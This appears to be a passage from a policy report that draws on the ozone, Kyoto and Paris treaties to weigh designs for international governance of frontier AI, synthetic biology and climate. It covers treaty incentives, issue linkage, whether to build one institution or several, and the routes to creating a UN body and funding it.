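Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but it also required a new scientific assessment at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to end the use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. A modest first agreement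 with fixed review dates is one way out of the dilemma that the AI panel describes, because it lets governments act on a warning and then tighten or relax the limits as they learn more.

The parties to the ozone treaty can also tighten existing limits without unanimity. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries binds every member, although in practice the parties have agreed by consensus. A government that knows it could be outvoted has less reason to block consensus. The climate convention has no such voting rule.

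Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It resisted controls for years, then supported an international limit in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, which would be profitable only if a rule kept the cheaper CFCs off the market.

The United States also had a strong reason to act. Its environmental agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Even if no other country did anything, American cuts would have brought the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion. It therefore didn't face the collective-action problem described earlier, because the benefits of cutting alone exceeded the cost.

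Experts from industry helped to make the limits practical. One of the ozone treaty's assessment panels is made up largely of engineers and managers who know which products still need a banned chemical. If a company claims that no substitute exists, a competitor that has found one may sit on the same committee. Members also publicly disclose their interests. Whether Oweke is right to worry about technology company employees on the AI panel therefore depends partly on what they do there. They could help judge whether a safety measure is feasible, but would be less suited to judging how dangerous their employers' products are.

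### Trade bans and payments

Most other countries expected to gain less than the United States, so the protocol gave them further reasons to join. For example, its members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it.

In the earlier example of ten countries, a trade ban can make joining the treaty worthwhile, but only if enough others have joined. A cut costs the country making it 3 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, so a country that joins loses 2 on its own cut. Suppose a trade ban costs each country 0.5 for every trading partner on the other side of the treaty. If seven of the other nine countries have joined, a country that stays out loses 3.5 in trade. If it joins, it loses 2 on the cut and 1 in trade with the two countries still outside, or 3 in all, so it does better by joining. If only six have joined, staying out costs 3 and joining costs 3.5, so it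 stays out.

A treaty of this kind can fail if it starts with too few members, but once it has enough, the remaining states want to join. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, had joined, and eventually every UN member did.

Poorer countries still fairly objected that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 rich countries agreed to pay the extra costs the limits would impose on poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The resulting Multilateral Fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and rich and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. For larger programmes, the fund pays in instalments after checking that a country has cut its use of the chemicals as agreed, and it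 can reduce the payment if the country misses a target. Poorer countries also got about ten extra years to phase out most of them.

The Montreal Protocol has survived some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the problem without inspecting factories because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample.

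### What the ozone treaty achieved

Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the Montreal Protocol was first meant to control. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3% a year, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

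CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A 2007 study led by Guus Velders estimated that by 2010 the protocol would have cut greenhouse emissions by five or six times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. A 2021 study estimated that without controls on CFCs the world could have been 2.5 °C warmer by 2100, with about a third of that warming caused by damaged plants absorbing less carbon dioxide.

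These studies compare the treaty with a world in which nobody ever acted, which exaggerates the treaty's effect. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and, by its own figures, had a reason to do more. But voluntary cuts by a few rich countries would have left China and India free to build large CFC industries. Much of the treaty's effect probably came from preventing this.

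### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for industrialized countries, so China had none. The limits required an average cut to about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never joined. Canada had promised a cut of 6%, but its emissions rose, and in December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw.

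Under the Kyoto Protocol's tough penalty, a country that exceeded its limit by one tonne had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period. But it could avoid this by leaving the treaty or refusing a target for the next period, so the penalty bound only countries that were willing to accept it.

All 36 countries that had emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol and stayed in it met those targets, nine of them by buying credits for reductions made elsewhere. Much of the overall cut came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, which happened before the protocol existed. Economists estimate the protocol's effect by comparing its members with similar countries that had no target. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2012 that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making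 the goods it imports. A 2019 study also put the reduction in emissions at about 7%, while one from 2017 found little sign of any effect.

If Aichele and Felbermayr are right, the members partly replaced their own emissions with emissions in other countries. An AI agreement that left out a major developer could fail in the same way. Member countries would host fewer training runs, but their companies might buy models trained elsewhere.

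The Paris Agreement of 2015 got almost every country to join by requiring less of them. Each country sets its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance is not allowed to punish anyone. When governments adopted the agreement, projected warming this century was about 3 to 3.5 °C. In 2025 UNEP estimated 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments keep their latest promises, and 2.8 °C under existing policies.

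Nobody can say how much of that improvement the Paris Agreement caused, because almost every country joined, leaving no good comparison group. Solar panels also became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, thanks partly to German subsidies and Chinese factories that predate the agreement. The agreement may have encouraged governments to adopt the cheaper technology sooner, but its members still emitted more in 2024 than in any earlier year.

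### Which treaties work

The ozone treaty's success is unusual. In 2022 Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They concluded that most treaties, except those on trade and finance, had failed to achieve what governments intended. Of the features governments could choose, only enforcement seemed to offer a chance of better results for treaties on the environment, human rights and security.

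That is a serious warning for anyone proposing an agency that would only hold meetings and collect reports. But governments choose which treaties to join, and they may accept strict enforcement only when they already mean to comply. In trade treaties, each side also wants what the other offers and can withhold its own side of the exchange, an advantage that no clause can create. In the studies that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed, countries could not be assigned to treaties at random, so some effects attributed to enforcement may have happened without it.

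Many such studies also compare members with non-members, so they miss benefits that reach both, such as cheaper technology, and can't easily measure the effect of a treaty that everyone has joined. The general finding is therefore more useful as a reason for scepticism than as a forecast for any particular agency. The ozone and climate treaties do fit the pattern. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries outside it a reason to join, the Kyoto Protocol's penalty was easy to escape, and the Paris Agreement has no penalty.

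### The climate regime in late 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US withdrawal from 66 international organizations and treaties, including the climate convention and the IPCC. The United States had already given notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and that withdrawal took effect later the same month. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organizations may nominate them. The order did not include the ozone treaties. American manufacturers had backed the Montreal Protocol's latest amendment, which limits the gases that replaced CFCs, partly because they expected to sell the next generation of substitutes.

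With the United States absent, the other parties failed to agree on an overall text at COP31 in November. Their accounts of the failure differ. Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but that the European Union then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The EU said that the final text ignored the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier promises, and it rejected the argument that consensus justified a weak result (Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*).

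The mention of trade matters because trade measures did much to make the ozone treaty work. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and some other goods. Several exporting countries call this protectionism. Trade measures on carbon could affect far more of the world economy than the ban on trade in a few ozone-depleting chemicals did, because making nearly anything emits carbon.

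Separate negotiations on cutting emissions also ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) attributes this account to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank that blames rich countries for much of the conference's failure.

Talks on payments at COP31 went little better. The year before, the parties had called on rich countries to at least triple, by 2035, the money they provide for adapting to climate change, according to the Sunday Times' *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025). At COP31 they could not agree on what amount to triple or how to track progress. Countries pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029. A separate fund for damage from climate change had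 received requests for $2.8 billion from 119 developing countries.

The ozone fund has a much easier job than climate funds do. It pays the extra cost of replacing particular equipment, which engineers can estimate, and it can check whether a country then uses less of a chemical. Climate money has to cover everything from sea walls to power stations, and governments have never agreed on which payments count as climate finance. Poorer countries also have a claim to help with damage they did little to cause, so it would be unfair to make all climate money depend on their own emissions cuts.

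### How well the ozone conditions fit AI and biology

AI and synthetic biology share some of the conditions that helped the ozone treaty. In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA fits those conditions best.

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes for the largest models, no for copies of open ones | Fairly few large suppliers, but many small ones |
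| A good substitute | Yes, within a few years | None for a more capable model | Honest customers get the same product |
| Acting alone pays | Yes for the United States | Disputed | Partly, since dangerous buyers can go elsewhere |
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Yes, from air samples | Chips and electricity, but not abilities | Yes, by placing test orders |
| Trade pressure | Ban on trade with non-members | Chips, but with little force against the United States or China | Import ban on unscreened DNA |

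The largest difference between AI and CFCs is that advanced AI has no substitute. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell something else to the same customers. A company that agrees not to train a stronger model has only its existing models to offer, and a rival that breaks the agreement will have a better one. This could change if researchers found a much safer training method that reduced performance only slightly. A rule requiring that method would resemble the rule against CFCs, and the companies that had mastered it would want their competitors to be bound by the rule.

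Whether a country benefits from restraint when acting alone depends on how dangerous AI is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down for a while without an agreement if the danger is high enough. The American estimate of 1987 similarly implied that a country could benefit from limiting CFCs on its own, and it persuaded people because doctors could count skin cancers. Nobody can make a comparable count for a loss of control over AI, so a trusted scientific panel is more important, but its job is also harder.

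The ten-country example also changes when two of the countries have about 90% of the computing power. An AI agreement would not gain members one at a time until the rest wanted to join. If the United States and China both joined, most other countries would have strong reasons to follow, because they depend on those two countries' models or chips. If either refused, a trade ban by the members would do little to persuade it.

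Screening DNA orders is much closer to the ozone case. A rule would be a small burden on honest customers, and careful suppliers would have a reason to support it, as DuPont had with CFCs. But an import ban would work less well than the ban on CFCs. A small country that went on making CFCs could do little damage to the ozone layer, while a disease made possible by one careless DNA supplier could reach countries that had banned that supplier's products. An agreement on DNA would therefore need to cover nearly every supplier, including those in countries with little money for regulation.

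A fund could help with that at a modest cost. The Multilateral Fund had to pay to replace factories and equipment, while a small DNA supplier mainly needs software, an up-to-date list of dangerous sequences and somebody to ask about a suspicious order. IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva, already gives away screening software.

The ozone treaty is a poorer guide to the rest of synthetic biology. Research on dangerous pathogens and the release of engineered organisms involve thousands of different projects, some of them valuable, so there is no single product to phase out. Governments would have to judge projects case by case, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement than counting tonnes of a chemical.

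## One institution for several technologies, or one for each

Some writers want one institution to cover AI, synthetic biology and climate change. The ozone treaty, by contrast, began with one family of industrial chemicals, so governments could design its limits, trade ban and fund for a single problem. According to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, few studies have examined whether international law or the UN is fit to deal with global catastrophes in general. Most of the evidence on combining subjects comes from older fields such as trade, the environment and the law of the sea.

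### Why build together

In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Metzl argues that pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons and runaway AI all come from the same failure of collective action. He compares dealing with them one at a time to making a new vaccine for each flu virus instead of a universal vaccine that targets what the viruses share. He writes that "we lose" if we solve some of these problems but not the others.

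Partial success would still reduce the total risk. If three technologies each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 27%. Making one of them completely safe would cut that to 19%, even if the risk from the other two stayed the same. The vaccine comparison is also loose, because flu viruses share molecules that a vaccine can attack, while emissions, laboratory safety and frontier AI are different kinds of collective-action problem. A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

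Metzl's argument is stronger when solving one problem can make another worse. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Montreal Protocol encouraged this switch, and that no central authority managed the overlap between environmental treaties. Governments did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016. Solar geoengineering could cause a similar conflict, because some of the particles that would cool the planet could also slow the ozone layer's recovery. Still, governments addressed HFCs by amending the Montreal Protocol, without merging it with the climate convention.

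The technologies are also starting to merge. In 2013, Wilson gave this as a main reason for a single treaty in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. He expected AI to create new biological technologies, and AI tools that redesign proteins now do some of this. A company can train such a tool with far less computing power than a frontier model, so an AI inspectorate that watched only the largest training runs would miss it. Biological inspectors would visit laboratories and might never look at the software. One body would be less likely to leave this gap, though two could close it by agreeing which of them covers such tools.

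Small countries would benefit from fewer meetings. In the second half of 2026, a government that wanted a say in all three fields had to send people to Geneva twice, for AI and for biological weapons, to Nairobi and Yerevan for biodiversity, and to Antalya for climate. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) notes that some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties. Cihon and colleagues add that each separate organization has to hire its own AI experts, who are in high demand. But a single agency would still need separate meetings on gene drives and AI agents, and few diplomats could handle both. Most of the savings would be on travel, offices and paperwork.

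Experience in one field can also help another. The OECD thinks that no single approach suits every emerging technology, but that a general framework could provide a common language and tools for recurring problems. Metzl similarly wants to make it easier for one field to borrow scientific panels or registries of risky research from another. This doesn't require a merger, since the UN's AI panel already resembles the IPCC in several ways even though the two belong to different parts of the UN system.

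### Designs for several technologies

Metzl proposes that each country appoint one coordinator for all common global challenges. Most countries already have a climate coordinator, but he fears that adding one for AI, one for synthetic biology and one for nuclear weapons would leave officials working against each other. A new UN body would bring the national coordinators together, run regular crisis exercises and coordinate the response to emergencies. It would also grade every country's preparedness each year. Metzl does not want one set of rules for all uses of engineered biology and would let countries regulate in line with their own values.

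The grades would be easy to produce but hard to get right. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had high death rates from Covid-19. The exercises would probably be more useful, because officials who practise together find problems, such as wrong telephone numbers, before an emergency.

Wilson's treaty would go much further. It would at first cover AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology (engineering materials and machines at the molecular scale). Wilson's earlier essay, *Emerging Technologies* (2012), also included geoengineering. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives would regulate the technologies from day to day. It could require permits, set safety rules for laboratories or ban a technology altogether. The more dangerous laboratories would have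 to register, give notice of certain work and open their records to international inspectors. Governments that failed to regulate their laboratories properly would be liable for any significant damage.

Member states could overrule the experts or change the treaty by a simple or two-thirds majority vote, and changes would bind all of them. Wilson takes this rule from the ozone treaty, but a two-thirds vote under that treaty can only adjust the limits on chemicals it already lists. Adding a new chemical, as governments did with HFCs, takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. Wilson would let a majority impose controls on a whole new technology, even in countries that voted against them. In his 2012 essay, he expected countries to want a veto, which is probably more realistic.

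No existing agency is an obvious place for such a treaty. Wilson and Baum find that AI and geoengineering fall outside WHO's health mandate, and that engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside UNEP's environmental mandate. They lean towards a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later.

Wallach and Marchant (2013), in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, prefer a separate coordinating committee for each technology. Each committee would act as an "issue manager" within one country, they explain in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology). It would collect the existing laws and voluntary codes, point out gaps and contradictions, and bring companies, officials and critics together. It would look for voluntary solutions first and turn to new laws only if voluntary ones would not work. *Beyond Cost‐Benefit Analysis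 in the Governance of Synthetic Biology* applies the same idea to synthetic biology.

A committee like this can only persuade, so all sides have to trust it. The International Council on Nanotechnology, the closest precedent that Wallach and Marchant found, got most of its money from companies that paid $50,000 a year for membership, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. Public funding would make such a committee easier to trust, but companies could still ignore its advice.

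The UN considered a shared arrangement, but only for emergencies. In 2021 Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform" for "complex global shocks", which the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* defines as sudden catastrophes with wide-ranging effects that states cannot handle alone. These could include a pandemic, the release of a biological agent or a major attack on computer networks. Guterres gave more detail in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). Kosolapova, a policy adviser who reviewed the plan, quotes its description of the platform as "a set of protocols that could be activated" when a shock occurred. The platform would not be a permanent organization.

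Some governments objected even to this. Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, called the idea contentious but quite feasible. In September 2024 governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on UN reform. In *Action 54(a)* of the pact, they asked the UN only to "consider approaches" to strengthening its response, within its existing powers and in consultation with member states. The wording does not mention a platform. The UN has since set up an internal task team to explore the options. The team may help UN offices work together, but no AI company or laboratory has to answer its questions.

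### Bargaining over several fields at once

A combined institution might also make agreements possible that would fail separately. Issue linkage means negotiating several matters as one package, so that losses on one are offset by gains on another. Suppose two countries, X and Y, are considering three deals, with these gains and losses:

| Deal | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | +4 | −1 | +3 |
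| Biology | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| AI and biology together | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| Climate | −6 | +2 | −4 |
| All three together | −3 | +4 | +1 |

Y rejects the AI deal and X rejects the biology deal, because neither will accept a loss. Together, the two deals leave both countries better off. X could instead pay Y between 1 and 4 to accept the AI deal alone, which would also leave both better off. Linking deals is most useful where such a payment would be politically impossible, as one from the United States to China probably would be.

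Adding the climate deal turns X's gain of 3 into a loss of 3, so X blocks all three deals. Y, which gains 4, could pay X more than 3 to accept them. But a payment of 3.5 would leave each country with only 0.5, and both would prefer the first two deals alone. X loses more from the climate deal than Y gains, so no payment between them can make adding it better for both.

If the climate deal instead left X worse off by 2 and Y better off by 6, Y could pay X between 2 and 6, and both would do better than with AI and biology alone. Negotiators should therefore add a subject only if its total gains exceed its total losses, counting the gains of any other countries that are willing to help pay.

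Linkage can also help enforce a package. If X broke its promises on biology, Y would be left with only the AI deal, which makes it worse off by 1, and would have good reason to abandon that too. X would be better off by 1 at first, but would then lose its whole gain of 3. However, linkage also means that a misunderstanding, such as Y wrongly blaming X for a laboratory leak, could end a working agreement on AI.

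The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a package of this kind. Governments negotiated it as a single text between 1973 and 1982. Coastal states got rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, naval powers got free passage through straits, and poorer countries were promised a share of the income from deep seabed mining. Most countries eventually joined, but the United States refused to sign, mainly because of the mining rules, and stayed out even after a 1994 agreement revised those rules. The United States could also lose interest in a combined treaty on AI, biology and climate because of the climate part alone, and an AI agreement would achieve little without US participation.

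A package of commitments may be easier to hold together if they all concern one field. Hatz describes a plan called "Chips for Peace", under which states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to states that stayed out. All three parts concern the same technology and mostly the same companies, so disliking climate policy would give a state no reason to reject them.

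### What a single body would risk

Different governments matter most in each field. An AI agreement needs the United States and China above all. A climate agreement also needs India, Russia and the big oil producers, and rules on synthetic biology need almost every country with a laboratory. If one body decided everything by consensus, a state with little stake in AI could block an AI rule to get its way on fossil fuels. According to the Turkish presidency, a dispute over trade blocked the main text at COP31 in much the same way.

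Suppose each of three treaties has a 70% chance of winning approval, and the objections to each are unrelated. If governments negotiate them separately, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes. If governments have to accept all three or none, the chance that any pass falls to 34%. Trading concessions across the treaties could raise that figure, but only if negotiators can find a trade that satisfies every country with a veto.

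Cihon and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether AI alone should have a central body. They call governance centralized if one umbrella organization has authority over a subject, and fragmented if a patchwork of organizations covers it. A patchwork is a regime complex if at least three sets of rules on the same subject have overlapping members and may interfere with each other. Most of the drawbacks of centralization they identify would probably be greater for a body covering several technologies.

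Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. The number of countries does not explain the whole difference, because the later talks also covered harder subjects, but a treaty on AI, biology and climate would involve many countries and hard subjects too. If negotiating it took 91 months from the end of 2026, governments would finish in mid-2034 and would still have to ratify it.

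A body that wants every country as a member may also have to require little of them. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement partly so that the US president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States left anyway. A smaller group can agree on stricter rules for one subject and invite others to join later. This is harder when the same agreement also covers two other fields.

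Size can also bring influence. Cihon and colleagues' main example of a powerful central body is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose common rules are the foundation of most international trade. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. This makes the WTO a mixed example for a climate agency, because a trade ban did much to make the ozone treaty work. The WTO has also proved easier to damage than it looked. In December 2019 its appeals court stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Countries that lost a case could then file appeals that no judges were available to hear.

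One central body also gives companies a single place to lobby. Cihon and colleagues cite claims of undue corporate influence on WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic. A later review found no evidence of wrongdoing, though it criticized WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret. Splitting the work among several bodies does not remove the danger of undue influence, because a large company or government can send people to every meeting, while a small country or charity has to choose which ones to attend.

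Separate institutions also let governments take an issue to whichever body suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries moved disputes over patents and copyright away from a UN trade body where developing countries had more influence, first to a specialized agency and then to the WTO. But campaigners and smaller states have also used this tactic, which would not be possible under a single body. When talks on landmines under the treaty on conventional arms produced too little, they negotiated a separate ban, which took effect in 1999.

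Robert Keohane and David Victor, who helped develop the idea of regime complexes, argued in 2011 that a loose set of institutions could serve climate policy better than one comprehensive treaty. Governments could adapt each institution separately and make progress in one while another was stuck. The limits on HFCs fit this argument, since governments agreed on them without waiting for the climate conference. However, emissions have kept rising, and a flexible set of institutions can leave no one responsible for the hardest part of a problem.

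### Too much power in one place

A body able to enforce rules in all three fields would hold unusual power. It might decide which companies could train a model, which laboratories could work on a virus and how far anyone could cool the planet. A government or company that gained control of it could use it against rivals in all three fields. Its records would also be valuable to spies, who might break into a single computer system and find the locations of AI chips, the weaknesses of frontier models and a list of dangerous genetic sequences.

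Day accepts that a central authority could act quickly but argues for spreading decisions more widely. He points out that small groups have made many of the most dangerous decisions in recent history, such as testing the first atomic bomb while some of its scientists thought it might ignite the atmosphere. He also cites research in which diverse groups solved problems better than groups of the most able individuals. That result comes from a mathematical model and computer simulations, so it is weak evidence about how officials would handle a real emergency.

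His example of banks and computer networks, which can cut off a failing part before the trouble spreads, fits the question better. Separate agencies offer similar protection, because a corrupt or mistaken director of one has no authority over the others.

Supporters of a single body can reply that a few companies and two governments already hold most of the power over AI, and that a UN body would give other countries some of it. This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but three agencies could spread power at least as well as one.

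The danger grows with the body's powers. A shared training office could do little harm even if it were badly run. An inspectorate that could close data centres and laboratories would need judges to hear appeals, fixed terms for its leaders, and a way for members to dismiss those leaders. Metzl wants his UN body to have "a high degree of depoliticized autonomy", which would protect it from pressure by powerful governments but also make its mistakes harder for governments to correct. This may be acceptable for a body that would mostly coordinate and advise. The same independence would be much harder to justify for Wilson's experts, who could ban a technology.

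### What the fields could share

Governments could combine some kinds of work without creating a single agency for everything.

| Function | What the fields could share | What each field needs for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A regular report on new risks; joint exercises | Specialists who recognize the signs |
| Incident reporting | A contact office that never closes | Its own definition of an incident; investigators |
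| Training and money | Courses for officials; help with drafting laws; one application form | Laboratory practice, AI testing or emissions accounting |
| Standards | Rules on conflicts of interest; fixed review dates | Technical limits |
| Inspection | Transport, translators, security checks on staff | Inspectors, instruments and access agreements |

Early warning would gain the most from a single institution covering several technologies, because single-field experts are likely to miss risks that arise between fields. In 2021 Guterres proposed that the UN regularly publish a "Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report", according to Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023). A survey of 189 futurists and related experts from 54 countries strongly supported the idea, though futurists could be expected to favor it. A better reason for the report is that it would cost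 little and wouldn't require any government to admit inspectors. Its writers would need enough independence to name risks that powerful members would prefer not to discuss.

A shared office for incident reports could connect events that look unrelated. Suppose an AI agent disrupts the computers of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. Health officials might treat this as a power failure, and AI officials might treat it as a routine break-in. An office that received both reports could see that someone should check the freezers where the viruses are kept. But the fields need different rules on publication. Announcing an outbreak early lets people protect themselves, while announcing a weakness in an AI system before its developer has fixed it helps attackers. The office could receive every report and pass it to specialists in that field, who would decide what to publish.

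Training is the easiest function to share. In a small country, the same few officials may have to deal with AI, biotechnology and climate. One course on how to write a licensing law or question a company's risk assessment would help them in all three fields. It would not teach them how to judge a particular model or organism, so they would still need outside specialists.

Inspection is much less suited to a single institution, although one inspectorate has covered several technologies before. After the Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and left nuclear matters to the IAEA. The two organizations shared aircraft and a monitoring centre in Baghdad, but each kind of weapon still needed its own experts. Someone who can estimate plutonium from samples has no particular skill in interpreting a data centre's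 electricity use or a laboratory's notebooks.

Separate inspectorates also limit the damage when a government stops cooperating. If the IAEA had also been inspecting Iran's biological laboratories and data centres in 2025, it would probably have lost access to those too when Iran suspended cooperation. Separate agencies can still lend each other staff. In 2013, the UN team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria included specialists from the OPCW and WHO.

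Governments could also start with separate bodies and combine more of their work later. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular reviews of whether the bodies coordinate, whether their rules conflict, and whether they fill new gaps as they appear. They name the OECD and a committee of UN agency heads as possible reviewers. If reviewers found that neither the AI body nor the synthetic biology body was checking protein-design tools, for example, governments could give the job to one of them or set up a joint unit. Many separate trade agreements came together in the WTO in a similar way, but that took nearly half a century.

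## How a new UN body is created and which governments object

Governments have to create each new agency by a vote or a treaty. A vote is quicker, but a treaty can give inspectors rights that a General Assembly vote cannot.

### A General Assembly resolution

The General Assembly can create a subsidiary organ by majority vote. Under the UN Charter, decisions on the budget and other "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. When the Assembly appointed the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, 80 votes would have been enough even under the two-thirds rule.

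No state has a veto in the Assembly, so this route can be fast. The Assembly created UNEP in December 1972, six months after a conference in Stockholm recommended it. In March 2006 it created the Human Rights Council by 170 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. The council first met three months later.

A large state that loses such a vote can refuse to take part. The United States joined the Human Rights Council in 2009, left in 2018, returned in 2022 and ended its participation in 2025, and the council kept working throughout. But the council mostly investigates and criticizes, which it can do without a government's help, whereas an AI body that had to examine American models would need American cooperation.

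The Security Council can also set up a body and give it powers that bind every state, as it did with the inspectors it sent to Iraq. This takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the Council could not impose inspectors on the United States or China, which both have a veto.

### A treaty for a specialized agency

Governments create a specialized agency by negotiating a constitution, signing it and then ratifying it. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament. The agency starts work once enough states have ratified, and later makes an agreement with the UN. WHO's constitution needed 26 ratifications by UN members and took effect in April 1948, 21 months after governments signed it.

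The UN Industrial Development Organization began work as a subsidiary organ in the 1960s. Governments adopted a constitution for it in 1979, but at least 80 states had to ratify it, and the organization did not become a specialized agency until 1985. It kept working in the meantime, so governments that want an AI agency could likewise create one by resolution and negotiate the treaty later.

A recent treaty on protecting life in the high seas shows how long ratification takes now. Governments adopted it in June 2023. It reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). It took effect in January 2026, eight years after the Assembly decided in 2017 to start formal negotiations.

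One large state can prevent the creation of a specialized agency. The United States proposed an International Trade Organization, and 53 states signed its charter in 1948. But Congress never approved the charter, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950. Most other governments did not want a trade body without the world's largest economy.

A large state can also leave a UN body after joining. The United States withdrew from WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Even a president who wanted to join an AI agency would need approval from Congress. A treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although Congress approved joining WHO by an ordinary joint resolution.

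### An organization with its own statute

The IAEA also rests on a treaty, but it is not a specialized agency. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from the five leading nuclear states (Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States), so none of the five could block the agency alone.

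The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is much harder to bring into force, because all 44 states on a list must ratify it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organization provisionally runs more than 300 monitoring stations, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

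The IAEA's compromise would be hard to copy for AI, because AI has two leading states instead of five. Either the United States or China could block an AI statute that required both to ratify. If the statute required neither, the agency might start with access to only a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

### A coalition outside the UN

Governments can also sign a treaty without asking the UN. One example is the convention on AI, human rights and democracy from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the first signatures in September 2024 and the European Union's ratification in May 2026. Canada, Israel and Japan have also signed. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including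 at least three from Council of Europe members. It does not cover national defence and has no inspectors.

A coalition has no authority over states that don't join, but it may have some over their companies. President Macron argued in November 2026 that AI companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Few companies would readily give up access to the European Union's roughly 450 million people.

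| Route | What it needs | Past case | If a large state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Majority, or two-thirds on important questions | UNEP: six months from recommendation to creation | The body works, but without that state's help |
| Specialized agency | Treaty and a set number of ratifications | WHO: 21 months from signature; UN Industrial Development Organization: six years | The agency may never start, or may lose money later |
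| Organization with its own statute | Treaty; may require particular states | IAEA: three and a half years from proposal | It depends on whether the treaty names that state |
| Coalition outside the UN | Whatever its members choose | Council of Europe convention: 20 months from first signatures to EU ratification | Members can put pressure on its companies |

### Who would pay

The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If a new AI agency used the same formula and had a regular budget the size of the IAEA's, about €400 million, it would lose about €88 million a year if the United States didn't pay and about €168 million if neither country paid.

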